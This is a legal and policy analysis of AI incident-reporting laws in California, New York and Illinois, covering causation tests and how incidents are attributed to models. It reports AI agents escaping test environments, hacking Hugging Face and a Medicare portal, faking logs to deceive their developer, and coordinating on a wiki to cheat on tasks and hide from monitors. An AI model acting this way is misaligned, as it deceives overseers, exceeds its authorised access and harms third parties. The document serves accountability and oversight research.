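On 10 August the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES responsible for homeland security, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

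It is unclear from either remark which condition the breach failed. The word "threshold" fits the casualty and loss figures better than it fits the deception category, which has no figures, so Snow may have been thinking mainly of harm. If so, his answer is the closest there is to an official endorsement of the strict reading, but a weak one, because he spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its report, when the public had not yet heard about the faked logs. Cal OES did not change its position after that evidence came out.

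Critics object that hundreds of agents escaped their developer, attacked a third party and went unnoticed, and that the law written for frontier AI did not require anyone to tell the state. The statement to Mission Local is true but does not answer this criticism, since few people want the state to receive a report every time somebody steals a password at an AI company.

The office's view does not bind the courts. If the Attorney General sued for a penalty, a judge would interpret the text independently.

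In July, Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but did not regard the work as finished. In September he told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill", and that critics who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction had been wrong. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told the same outlet that they did not regret opposing it.

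Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the hearing it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the thresholds when the legislature passed SB 53. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law makes this hard to find out because the developer first decides whether an event qualifies, and the reports are confidential. Silence could therefore mean that nothing reportable has happened or that a company has withheld something.

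Newsom's office rejected the criticism of his veto. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said he had signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly right, because the law's annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom has since signed two bills on AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents.

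### What the Attorney General has learned

While Cal OES explained why it had no report to review, the state's Department of Justice used its ordinary investigative powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the breach in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes it as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company, alongside monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law.

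Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the number reported to his office also exceeds what outside researchers had found on their own.

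IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company reported these 80 cases and that they are not all confirmed cyberattacks. The list might include an agent that strayed briefly onto a forbidden website alongside the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The complaint's more serious examples include attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information and a case in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

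Even so, the figure is the best available measure of what SB 53 leaves out. The incidents were reportable as a loss of control only if someone died or was injured. The state learned the number only because a well-publicised attack led to an investigation. If Hugging Face had failed to notice the intrusion or kept quiet about it, the Attorney General might never have asked.

The investigation has also begun to answer two questions that Arnold and Llerena raised in July: how OpenAI had detected the breach, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. Mission Local reports that the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored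 its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

The complaint blames OpenAI for the other questions that remain open, accusing it of answering the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity", and that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

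The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Neither law has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. California courts allow the state to use the Unfair Competition Law against a business practice that another statute forbids, so a failure to report under SB 53 could in principle support such a claim. The state would then have to argue that an incident was reportable even though its own emergency office had placed it below the threshold.

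The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. This allegation might matter more under SB 53 than the missing report. If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, the company could face a penalty even if no reportable incident occurred.

### How the gap arose

The earlier bills in both states would have required reports of many more events in which nobody was hurt. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both covered four broad kinds of event:

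| Text | Reportable without any harm | What the event must show |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed in 2024 and then vetoed | A model acting on its own and not at a user's request; theft or escape of model weights; critical failure of controls; unauthorised use to cause or enable critical harm | A demonstrably higher risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act, first version, passed in June 2025 | Much the same four kinds, including any unauthorised use of a frontier model | Demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm |
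| SB 53 as enacted, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk |

Wiener's claim about SB 1047 is therefore plausible. The breach involved agents acting on their own and a critical failure of OpenAI's controls, and the bill did not require proof of deception. But SB 1047 also required that an event demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. Arnold and Llerena think the similar requirement in current law is the most likely reason the breach would not qualify. OpenAI could have made the same argument under the vetoed bill, though it would have been a little weaker because the bill did not include the word "materially".

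Amendments made to SB 53 on 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The analysis's list of changes does not identify the categories. The most likely one is the category for stolen model weights, since such a theft is dangerous long before anyone is hurt.

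The amendments also removed the requirement that developers publish their assessments of the risks of models they use internally. Developers now send only confidential summaries to Cal OES. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so this change and the narrower incident categories both affected what outsiders could learn about it.

The same analysis still describes the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". After the amendments, an event that was high-risk but not severe was reportable only if it involved deception. The description may be an oversight, or it may reflect a view that the deception category was enough.

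The case for narrowing the law was reasonable, because every additional category takes companies time and gives officials more reports to read, and a small state office could miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones. This argument is weaker for SB 53 because its reporting duty is light. It requires a date, a short description and an explanation. If OpenAI had reported all of its 80 or more incidents, Cal OES would have received perhaps a few hundred pages.

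The deception category presumably survived because it already required materially increased catastrophic risk. The drafters could have applied the same requirement to stolen weights and loss of control, which would have excluded trivial cases without waiting for an injury, but they required harm instead.

New York's first version did much of what such a filter would do. It defined a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm or an event showing an increased risk of it. TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025) explains that developers had 72 hours to report one to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. If that version had been in force and had applied to the breach, the deadline would have fallen no later than 24 July, three days after OpenAI's public admission. OpenAI might still have disputed how much the breach revealed about the risk of critical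 harm, but it could not have relied on the absence of deception.

New York replaced "safety incident" with California's four categories when it rewrote the act. Governor Hochul signed the new wording on 27 March 2026, less than four months before the attack on Hugging Face.

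## Whether the model caused the harm

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers without a human intermediary, so nobody disputes what caused the breach. The cause is harder to establish when a terrorist consults a chatbot and then carries out an attack himself. He might have succeeded without the chatbot, or it might have told him only what he could have read in a library.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers a risk that a developer's activity "will materially contribute" to mass casualties or very large losses. The developer has to predict that contribution before any harm occurs, but the risk has materialised only if the contribution happened. If a group questions a frontier model about nerve agents, gives up, and later kills 60 people with a weapon it bought ready-made, the developer has nothing to report.

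None of the three states defines "materially contribute". Courts could apply any of several established tests of causation, and the same model could count as a cause of the harm under one test but not under another.

### But-for cause

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. To test for one, a court considers whether the harm would still have occurred without the defendant's conduct. If attackers who used a model would have made their weapon without it, the model is not a but-for cause, however much time it saved them.

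Whether a model is a but-for cause of the harm depends on what the attackers would have used instead. If a rival company's model would have helped them equally well, neither company's model is a but-for cause. As more companies reach the same level of ability, fewer models would meet this test, even if attackers came to depend on AI completely. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the harm would have happened if no such models existed.

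The test also fails when two causes operate together and either would have been enough. If two people start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, neither fire is a but-for cause, but courts hold both people responsible.

American courts often treat but-for causation as the default. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and a federal law lengthened the dealer's sentence if death "results from" the drug. Experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but could not say that he would have lived without it. The US Supreme Court held that this was not enough, and noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser rule.

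The state AI laws do use "contribute", but they also refer to harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so a developer might cite *Burrage* in its defence. This would probably not help, because "resulting from" connects the harm to the materialised risk, not to the model. If the attack is the materialised risk, it is plainly a but-for cause of the deaths.

### California's substantial-factor test

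California courts use a different formula in negligence cases, which they adopted after a child's death. Damechie Mitchell, who was 12 and could not swim, drowned in July 1985 on an outing with a friend's family. The friend, who was 14, took him into deep water on a paddleboard and tipped it over while the adults were not watching. The jury found the family negligent but decided that the negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death, a term the judge had defined with a but-for test.

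In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the Supreme Court of California disapproved the jury instruction on "proximate cause" because it thought the instruction could lead jurors to look for whatever was closest to the harm in time or space. In one experiment, 23% of participants misunderstood the term, taking it to mean "approximate cause", "estimated cause" or something they had made up. The court preferred to have juries decide whether the conduct was a substantial factor in bringing about the injury.

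This change is small, because the court also held that the new test "subsumes" the old one and usually gives the same answer. The two can differ when either of two causes would have been enough on its own to cause the harm, or when a similar but not identical harm would have happened anyway. They can also differ when someone's contribution is certain but insignificant, such as throwing a lighted match into a forest fire.

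The current standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2003), published on the legal website Justia, defines a substantial factor in causing harm as one that a reasonable person would think had contributed to it. The conduct must be "more than a remote or trivial factor", but it need not be the only cause. An optional sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A developer would want a court to include that sentence because it turns the question back into a but-for test.

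The test is easier for victims to meet when several sources have contributed to one injury. Charles Rutherford died of lung cancer after working for 40 years at a naval shipyard, where he breathed asbestos dust from many companies' products. He had also smoked about a pack a day for at least 30 years. Nobody could tell whose fibres had started the cancer. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc* (1997), the Supreme Court of California required his family to prove only that, in reasonable medical probability, a company's asbestos was a substantial factor in causing the cancer or contributing to his risk of it. The jury had assigned 1.2% of the fault to Owens-Illinois, and the company still had to pay. That percentage measures blame, not how much the company contributed to the cancer, but it suggests that a small participant in a large harm can count as one of its causes.

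*Rutherford* would suit a case in which attackers had asked several companies' models the same questions over many months. The state would not have to identify the answer that made the weapon work. It would still have to prove that each model's help had been a substantial factor, because the court refused to make the asbestos companies disprove causation.

### Material contribution in English law

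The phrase "material contribution" has a longer history in Britain. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker had developed a lung disease from breathing silica dust. Some of the dust came from a hammer, and his employer had no practical way to prevent it. The rest came from grinding machines whose extraction ducts the employer had illegally allowed to clog. The worker could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the illegal dust, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found the employer liable because that dust had materially contributed to the disease. The court counted any contribution that was more than trivial as material. The case was a Scottish appeal, but English courts have followed it.

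Help from a model can accumulate as dust does. If a group building a weapon asks 200 questions over a year and each answer saves it a little work, no single answer is decisive, but together they contribute to the weapon's creation. The comparison with dust is weaker if the model supplied one missing fact, because the group either needed that fact or did not.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, which caused mesothelioma, a cancer, and scientists could not determine which exposure was responsible. Under a but-for test, every employer would have escaped liability. The House of Lords held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the employer's asbestos had raised a woman's risk by only 18% above the risk from the general air in her area. The UK Supreme Court still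 found the employer liable.

Under this meaning of "materially contribute", a model would qualify if it had noticeably improved the attackers' chances, even if nobody could show that its advice had affected the outcome. However, English judges treat *Fairchild* as a narrow exception, created so that victims of proven wrongdoing would not go uncompensated, and incident reports do not compensate anyone. A supporter of the looser test could answer that it is also less burdensome here, because the developer has to send a short report, not pay damages.

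### Which meaning fits the state laws

SB 53's whistleblower chapter contains the best textual evidence that something can contribute to a result without being its but-for cause. In AGORA's copy, an employee who sues for retaliation must show that the protected activity was a "contributing factor" in what the company did. The company can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. That defence would be almost pointless if a contributing factor already had to be a but-for cause. The drafters may simply have copied a formula common in employment law, but the law they enacted does allow something to contribute to a result that would have happened anyway.

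The first version of New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 1047, covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's activities. Enabling something usually means making it possible, which is close to but-for causation. New York later changed the wording to "contribute", which is weaker. A footballer who scores the fourth goal in a 4–0 win contributes to the win, even though her team would have won without her.

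The word "materially" must exclude some contributions, but the law sets no numerical threshold. A court would probably choose something close to the test California judges already use, "more than a remote or trivial factor". Under that test, a model materially contributes to an attack if its help played a real part, even if the attackers might have succeeded without it. No court has yet interpreted the phrase, and a judge who cared most about predictability could still choose the but-for test.

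### Information that was already public

Two exclusions in the definition of catastrophic risk also work as causal tests. One excludes information in a model's output if the public could already find it "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than in a foundation model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this exclusion was among the late changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. It resembles a but-for test, on the reasoning that the model added nothing if anyone could have found the information elsewhere.

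The exclusion can give the opposite answer to a but-for test because it depends on whether the public could get the information, not on whether these attackers would have got it without the model. Suppose a model recites a passage from an out-of-print manual that three university libraries hold, and the attackers would never have found it themselves. The exclusion applies, although the model is a but-for cause of their success. If they could instead have got the same answer within a minute from a rival's chatbot, the model is not a but-for cause, yet the exclusion does not apply because the rival's chatbot is also a foundation model.

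SB 1047 would have excluded only information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably access, so the obscure manual might not have protected the developer. SB 53 does not include that limit.

The words "substantially similar form" matter most when a model combines many sources. The facts in a procedure may all be spread across 40 scientific papers, none of which contains the whole procedure. If "form" includes how the facts are selected and ordered, the model's version is not public. That reading fits the committee's explanation of the weapons limb, which contrasts finding information with putting it together. A developer would argue that a textbook chapter on the same subject is similar enough. The committee's summary describes the exclusion as covering information in "substantially the same form", which would protect developers less than the enacted wording.

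The exclusion also covers only information, not actions. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network, its developer cannot rely on the exclusion, even if every technique the agent used appears in a hacking manual. Troubleshooting is a less obvious case. When a model explains why a user's experiment failed, the general principles may be in any handbook, but the diagnosis of that particular experiment is not.

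Another problem arises if someone posts a model's answer on a website. The website is not a foundation model, so one could argue that the answer is now publicly accessible from another source and that no catastrophic risk arises when later users get it from the model. A court could avoid this result by reading "source" as the place where the information originated. Otherwise, the law would stop covering a model's dangerous advice once someone had published it.

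### Harm in combination with other software

The other exclusion covers harm "caused by a frontier model in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. This seems redundant, but the drafters evidently thought that a model could be one of the causes of a harm without materially contributing to it.

Suppose a criminal's ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment, sends each ransom note to a frontier model for translation. Because of a programming error, the ransomware stops if no translation arrives. The attack would have failed without the model, so the model is a but-for cause. But few people would call the translation a material contribution, so the exclusion would protect the developer.

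California's negligence law treats small causes differently. In *Mitchell*, the Supreme Court of California criticised lawyers who use "substantial" to excuse a defendant whose conduct was a minor but-for cause. It reasoned that each party should answer for its share of the harm. A reporting duty cannot be divided into shares, so a legislature has more reason to exclude trivial causes.

Many agents consist of a model and a program that gives it tools, a memory and the ability to retry failed steps. The program can make a model that is mediocre at hacking into a capable one, but the model still makes the decisions, so its contribution would normally be material. A frontier model's contribution is less clearly material if a smaller model plans and runs the attack and uses the frontier model only to rank a list of targets.

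SB 1047's version of the exclusion depended on whether the model had contributed to the *other software's ability* to cause harm. A frontier model that had written a computer virus would clearly have met that test, even if it had no role in the attack. Under SB 53, the model must have contributed to the harm itself, and a court could still find that writing the virus did so. But the incident must also involve the model doing one of the acts listed in the law, and if a person launches the virus, the model has not carried out an unsupervised cyberattack.

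### The person between the model and the harm

Courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal chain from anyone who made it easier. A homeowner who leaves a ladder in the garden does not usually have to pay if a burglar uses it to break in next door. Courts may decide otherwise if the crime was the very thing the defendant should have guarded against, as when a security firm leaves a vault open.

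That rule cannot apply in full to the weapons limb. The limb covers expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon, so a person almost always receives the help. If the attacker's choice always broke the chain of causation, the limb would cover almost nothing. The unsupervised-crime limb raises the problem less often, because the model itself carries out the conduct.

New York's legislature tried to write a rule for this. An early draft of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, excluded harm by an "intervening human actor" unless the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" that the person would inflict it. This is a test of uplift in ordinary words. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, also published by the New York State Senate, replaced it with three conditions:

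1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
3. Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The second condition would have been very hard to meet if "probable" meant more likely than not, because nobody releasing a chatbot expects that it will probably lead to a massacre. Courts have often read this old phrase more loosely, to cover the sort of thing that tends to happen, but a developer could still point out that mass poisonings are extremely rare. The third condition concerns what the developer could have done and has little to do with causation, so a model that nobody knew how to make safer would have been exempt. Because the rule was part of the definition of critical harm, it would also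 have narrowed the act's ban on releasing dangerous models.

The rewritten act published by the New York State Senate (2026) omits the intervening-actor rule. Route Fifty reported that Governor Hochul had proposed replacing the whole bill with wording taken almost directly from California's SB 53. SB 53 has no such rule, which is probably why it was dropped.

The rewritten act preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. New York lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the governor softened liability by letting companies distinguish what they controlled from what third parties did. If they mean this clause, it was not new, because the version passed in June already had a nearly identical one. The clause lets a developer make the argument but does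 not specify when it should succeed. The argument is a poor defence for failing to report, because a terrorist can be fully responsible for a murder to which a model also contributed.

### The probability that the model made the difference

Investigators can rarely rerun an attack without the model, but if they know its uplift they can estimate how likely it is that the model made the difference. Suppose 1,000 groups try to make a weapon. Ten would succeed without a model, and 14 succeed with one, so the uplift is 1.4. Four of the 14 successes needed the model, which is about 29%. In general, if RR (the relative risk) is the probability of success with the model divided by the probability without it, the probability of causation is:

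(RR − 1) / RR

| Uplift (RR) | Probability that a successful attack needed the model |
|---|---|
| 1.18 | 15% |
| 1.4 | 29% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.62 | 62% |
| 10 | 90% |

The figure of 1.4 is the estimate from the 2025 laboratory trial, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. At 0.74, the formula gives a negative number because a chatbot that lowers people's chances prevents more successes than it causes. The trial measured success at a typical laboratory task with harmless materials, so these percentages illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate the role of chatbots in any real attack.

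The formula assumes that the model never ruins an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. Without this assumption, it gives only the minimum share of successes that needed the model. For example, if bad advice from the model caused five of the original ten groups to fail, only five of the 14 successful groups would have succeeded anyway. The other nine, or 64%, needed the model, although the uplift is still 1.4. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland made a similar objection in 1999 to the way courts use relative risks.

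It also leaves out people who attempt an attack only because the model exists. In the earlier example, AI raised the number of groups from ten to 50 and multiplied each group's chance of success by 1.4, so the expected number of successful attacks is seven times as high. If one of the 50 groups succeeds, the probability that the attack would not have happened without AI is six in seven, or about 86%, although the uplift for any one group is only 1.4.

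The formula also does not account for a model that makes an attack worse. If a group would have killed 30 people without help but killed 70 because a model improved its plan, the model is a but-for cause of 40 deaths, too few to meet the threshold of more than 50. If the law requires only that the model contributed to the incident, all 70 deaths count.

### Why some courts require a doubled risk

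In most civil cases, a claimant must show that their claim is more likely true than not. The formula gives a probability above 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. American courts have therefore sometimes required people who blame a drug or chemical for an illness to show that exposure at least doubles the risk.

The best-known example involves Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that some parents blamed for birth defects. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law held that the parents had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, not just that it raised the risk, because otherwise most of the affected children would have had the same defects without it.

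The rule gives courts a clear line when doctors cannot tell from examining a patient what caused the disease, but it can be crude. If a chemical multiplies a risk by 1.9, it causes about 47% of the cases among exposed people, yet none of the people with the disease can win on the statistics alone. If it multiplies the risk by 2.1, all of them can, including the 48% whose disease it did not cause.

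A more basic problem is that the rule tests whether a model was probably *necessary*, while the state AI laws require only that it contributed. Statistics are also less important for proving what caused an attack than what caused a disease. Nobody can watch an asbestos fibre start a tumour, but investigators may be able to read the model's advice and see from the attackers' equipment that they followed it. That evidence can prove that the model contributed even if the attackers would probably have succeeded without it.

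Uplift can still help to show whether a contribution was material. If a model improved the attackers' chances by only 1%, it would be hard to call its help more than trivial. But researchers cannot measure uplift precisely enough to support a fixed threshold of 2. The interval from the 2025 trial includes both a reduction in novices' success and an uplift well above 2, so the trial could support either side in court.

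### One attack under every test

In this invented case, four people spend six months making a chemical weapon and release it in an exhibition hall, killing 120 people. They had struggled with one step of production, asked a frontier model about it and followed its advice. All the facts in the answer were in published manuals, but no manual combined them or addressed the group's problem. The group also used ordinary laboratory software. Experts estimate that 5% of such groups would succeed without a model and 7% with one, a 1.4-fold uplift.

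| Test | Would the model count as a cause? |
|---|---|
| But-for cause, more likely than not | No; the probability is about 29% |
| More than doubled risk | No; the uplift is 1.4 |
| Substantial factor, with the optional but-for sentence | No, on the experts' figures |
| Substantial factor, as in *Rutherford* | Probably; the advice raised the chance of success |
| Material contribution, as in *Bonnington* | Yes, if the advice was more than trivial |
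| Material increase in risk, as in *Fairchild* | Yes, if a court applied the exception here |
| RAISE Act, early draft | Probably; success was 40% more likely |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Probably not; the attack was not a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities |

The public-information exclusion probably does not protect the developer, because the manuals did not contain the answer in a similar form. If one of them had described the same fault and its remedy, the exclusion would apply even if the group had never heard of that manual. The laboratory software makes no difference, because the other exclusion depends on whether the model materially contributed to the harm.

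Evidence about this group could change most of the answers. Suppose the police find a notebook showing that the group had failed at the difficult step for five months, was about to give up, and succeeded the day after the model replied. The experts' 29% is an average over all such groups. The probability for this one would be much higher, so the model would probably pass the but-for test as well. If the notebook instead showed that one member had already found the remedy and only asked the model to confirm it, the model's contribution might be trivial under every test.

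The developer is unlikely to have seen the notebook when it decides whether to report. It would have at most a record of the conversations, which can show that its model gave useful advice but not whether the group already knew it. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief triggers the duty to report, so the conversations and news of the attack could be enough if "materially contribute" has the looser meaning. If the phrase requires but-for causation, the developer could reasonably wait to report until it has seen the notebook.

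## Tracing an incident to a particular model

To use a record of the conversations, investigators must know which company to ask for it. Attribution means showing with evidence which model took part in an incident, who developed it and who was using it. Investigators can answer one of these questions without the others. Hugging Face described the July 2026 attack on its servers five days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

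For the state laws, the developer's identity matters most, because the developer has to file the report. Investigators also need to know that the model was a frontier model, since a smaller one creates no duty to report. It matters less which of a company's frontier models was involved, and the report does not have to name it. But without the name, officials cannot compare the incident with the company's risk assessment for that model.

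### The evidence and who holds it

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can establish | Why it may disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of requests and answers | The developer, or a company that hosts the model | Which model answered, when and for which account | The company deletes old logs, or never kept any |
| Account and payment records | The developer and payment companies | Who probably used the model | Companies usually keep these longer than logs |
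| Agent transcripts, which record each step an agent took | Whoever runs the agent | What the agent did and how closely a person supervised it | Technical resets, deletion, or tampering by the agent |
| Traces on the victim's systems | The victim and its hosting company | When the attack happened and from which network addresses | Routine overwriting, repairs and clean-up |

The developer's logs are the best evidence of which model took part in an incident. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record which version answered each request. Traces on the victim's systems rarely identify a model, because a command from an agent looks much like the same command from a person. The speed of the commands may show that software sent them, but it doesn't show whose software it was.

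Developers may delete a model's logs before investigators need them. In 2025, OpenAI normally deleted logs of API requests after 30 days, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep none. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, but it sets no period for keeping logs of what a model did. If terrorists consulted a model a year before releasing a pathogen, the conversations might be deleted before anyone fell ill.

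### When the developer notices first

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, attributes the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases.

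Anthropic could easily identify the model because it runs Claude itself. It could also estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack. An estimate like this matters under the state laws because the unsupervised-crime limb does not apply to a model under meaningful human oversight. The victims could not have made the estimate from their own systems, where they would have seen the commands but not the instructions behind them.

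Outsiders could not check the account. Some security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders usually share so that others can look for the same attacker. Anthropic also did not publish its evidence that the group was Chinese. The day after publication, it corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", and nobody outside the company had the logs to measure the speed. Publishing indicators of compromise can show attackers how they were caught, but this is less of a concern in a confidential report to a government office.

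OpenAI took much longer to notice what one of its agents had done. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages released in November.

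OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August, which may be the same day in California. The company began the review because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It might never have found the breach without that unrelated incident.

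On 10 September, 29 days after the internal record, OpenAI emailed a public address that Services Australia uses for security tips. Staff opened the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September, and Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

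Services Australia had traces of the break-in on its systems all summer but did not notice them. Albanese said the official investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). After the email arrived, the agency went through its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. This is close to the best attribution possible, because two organisations can compare separate records. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and the agency rated the incident as low impact.

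Anthropic's evaluations led to a similar delay. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic could name the models because it had run the tests. Mission Local points out that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

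### When outsiders notice first

In May 2026, AI agents began using DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers, as a message board. They shared ways to cheat on tasks and hide from human monitors. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found more than 15,000 edits by agents while searching the internet for this kind of activity. Reuters published the story on 4 September, and NDTV carried it as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*.

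The researchers had no access to any developer's logs, so they relied on circumstantial evidence:

- About half the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.
- OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards.
- The agents stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

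Each clue is weak alone. Anyone can choose a username, Azure has many customers, and employees of an AI company might visit such a site out of curiosity. Together the clues made a strong case, and OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it. But they don't show which OpenAI model the agents ran on, and only OpenAI could establish that.

Evidence was also disappearing before anyone studied it, because the site's moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June. The researchers still documented about 18,000 posts by agents, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

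It is still unclear when OpenAI learned of the incident. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known for weeks, but the company's public statement gave no date. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI under EU law but would not say when. Nolan also reports that two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that one of them said the company had refused to answer.

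| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Public knew | From start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | About two months or more |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | At least three months for the earliest breach |
| German website | May 2026 | Weeks before 4 September, according to insiders | 4 September 2026 | At least three months |
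| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 24 September 2026 | About 14 weeks |

The Hugging Face attack became public within days because the victim detected and disclosed it. The other cases became public only after the developer disclosed them or volunteers found the evidence by chance.

### The terms of METR's investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders their closest access yet to a developer's own records. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August, examining about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could therefore estimate how much of the activity came from each model, which nobody had managed for the German website. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*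 (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR cannot rule out a small share from other models.

OpenAI set the period under review as the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository and ended with the last significant attack on Hugging Face. These dates excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

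The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about which models took part and how the agents behaved. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or how effectively the company had investigated and responded. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

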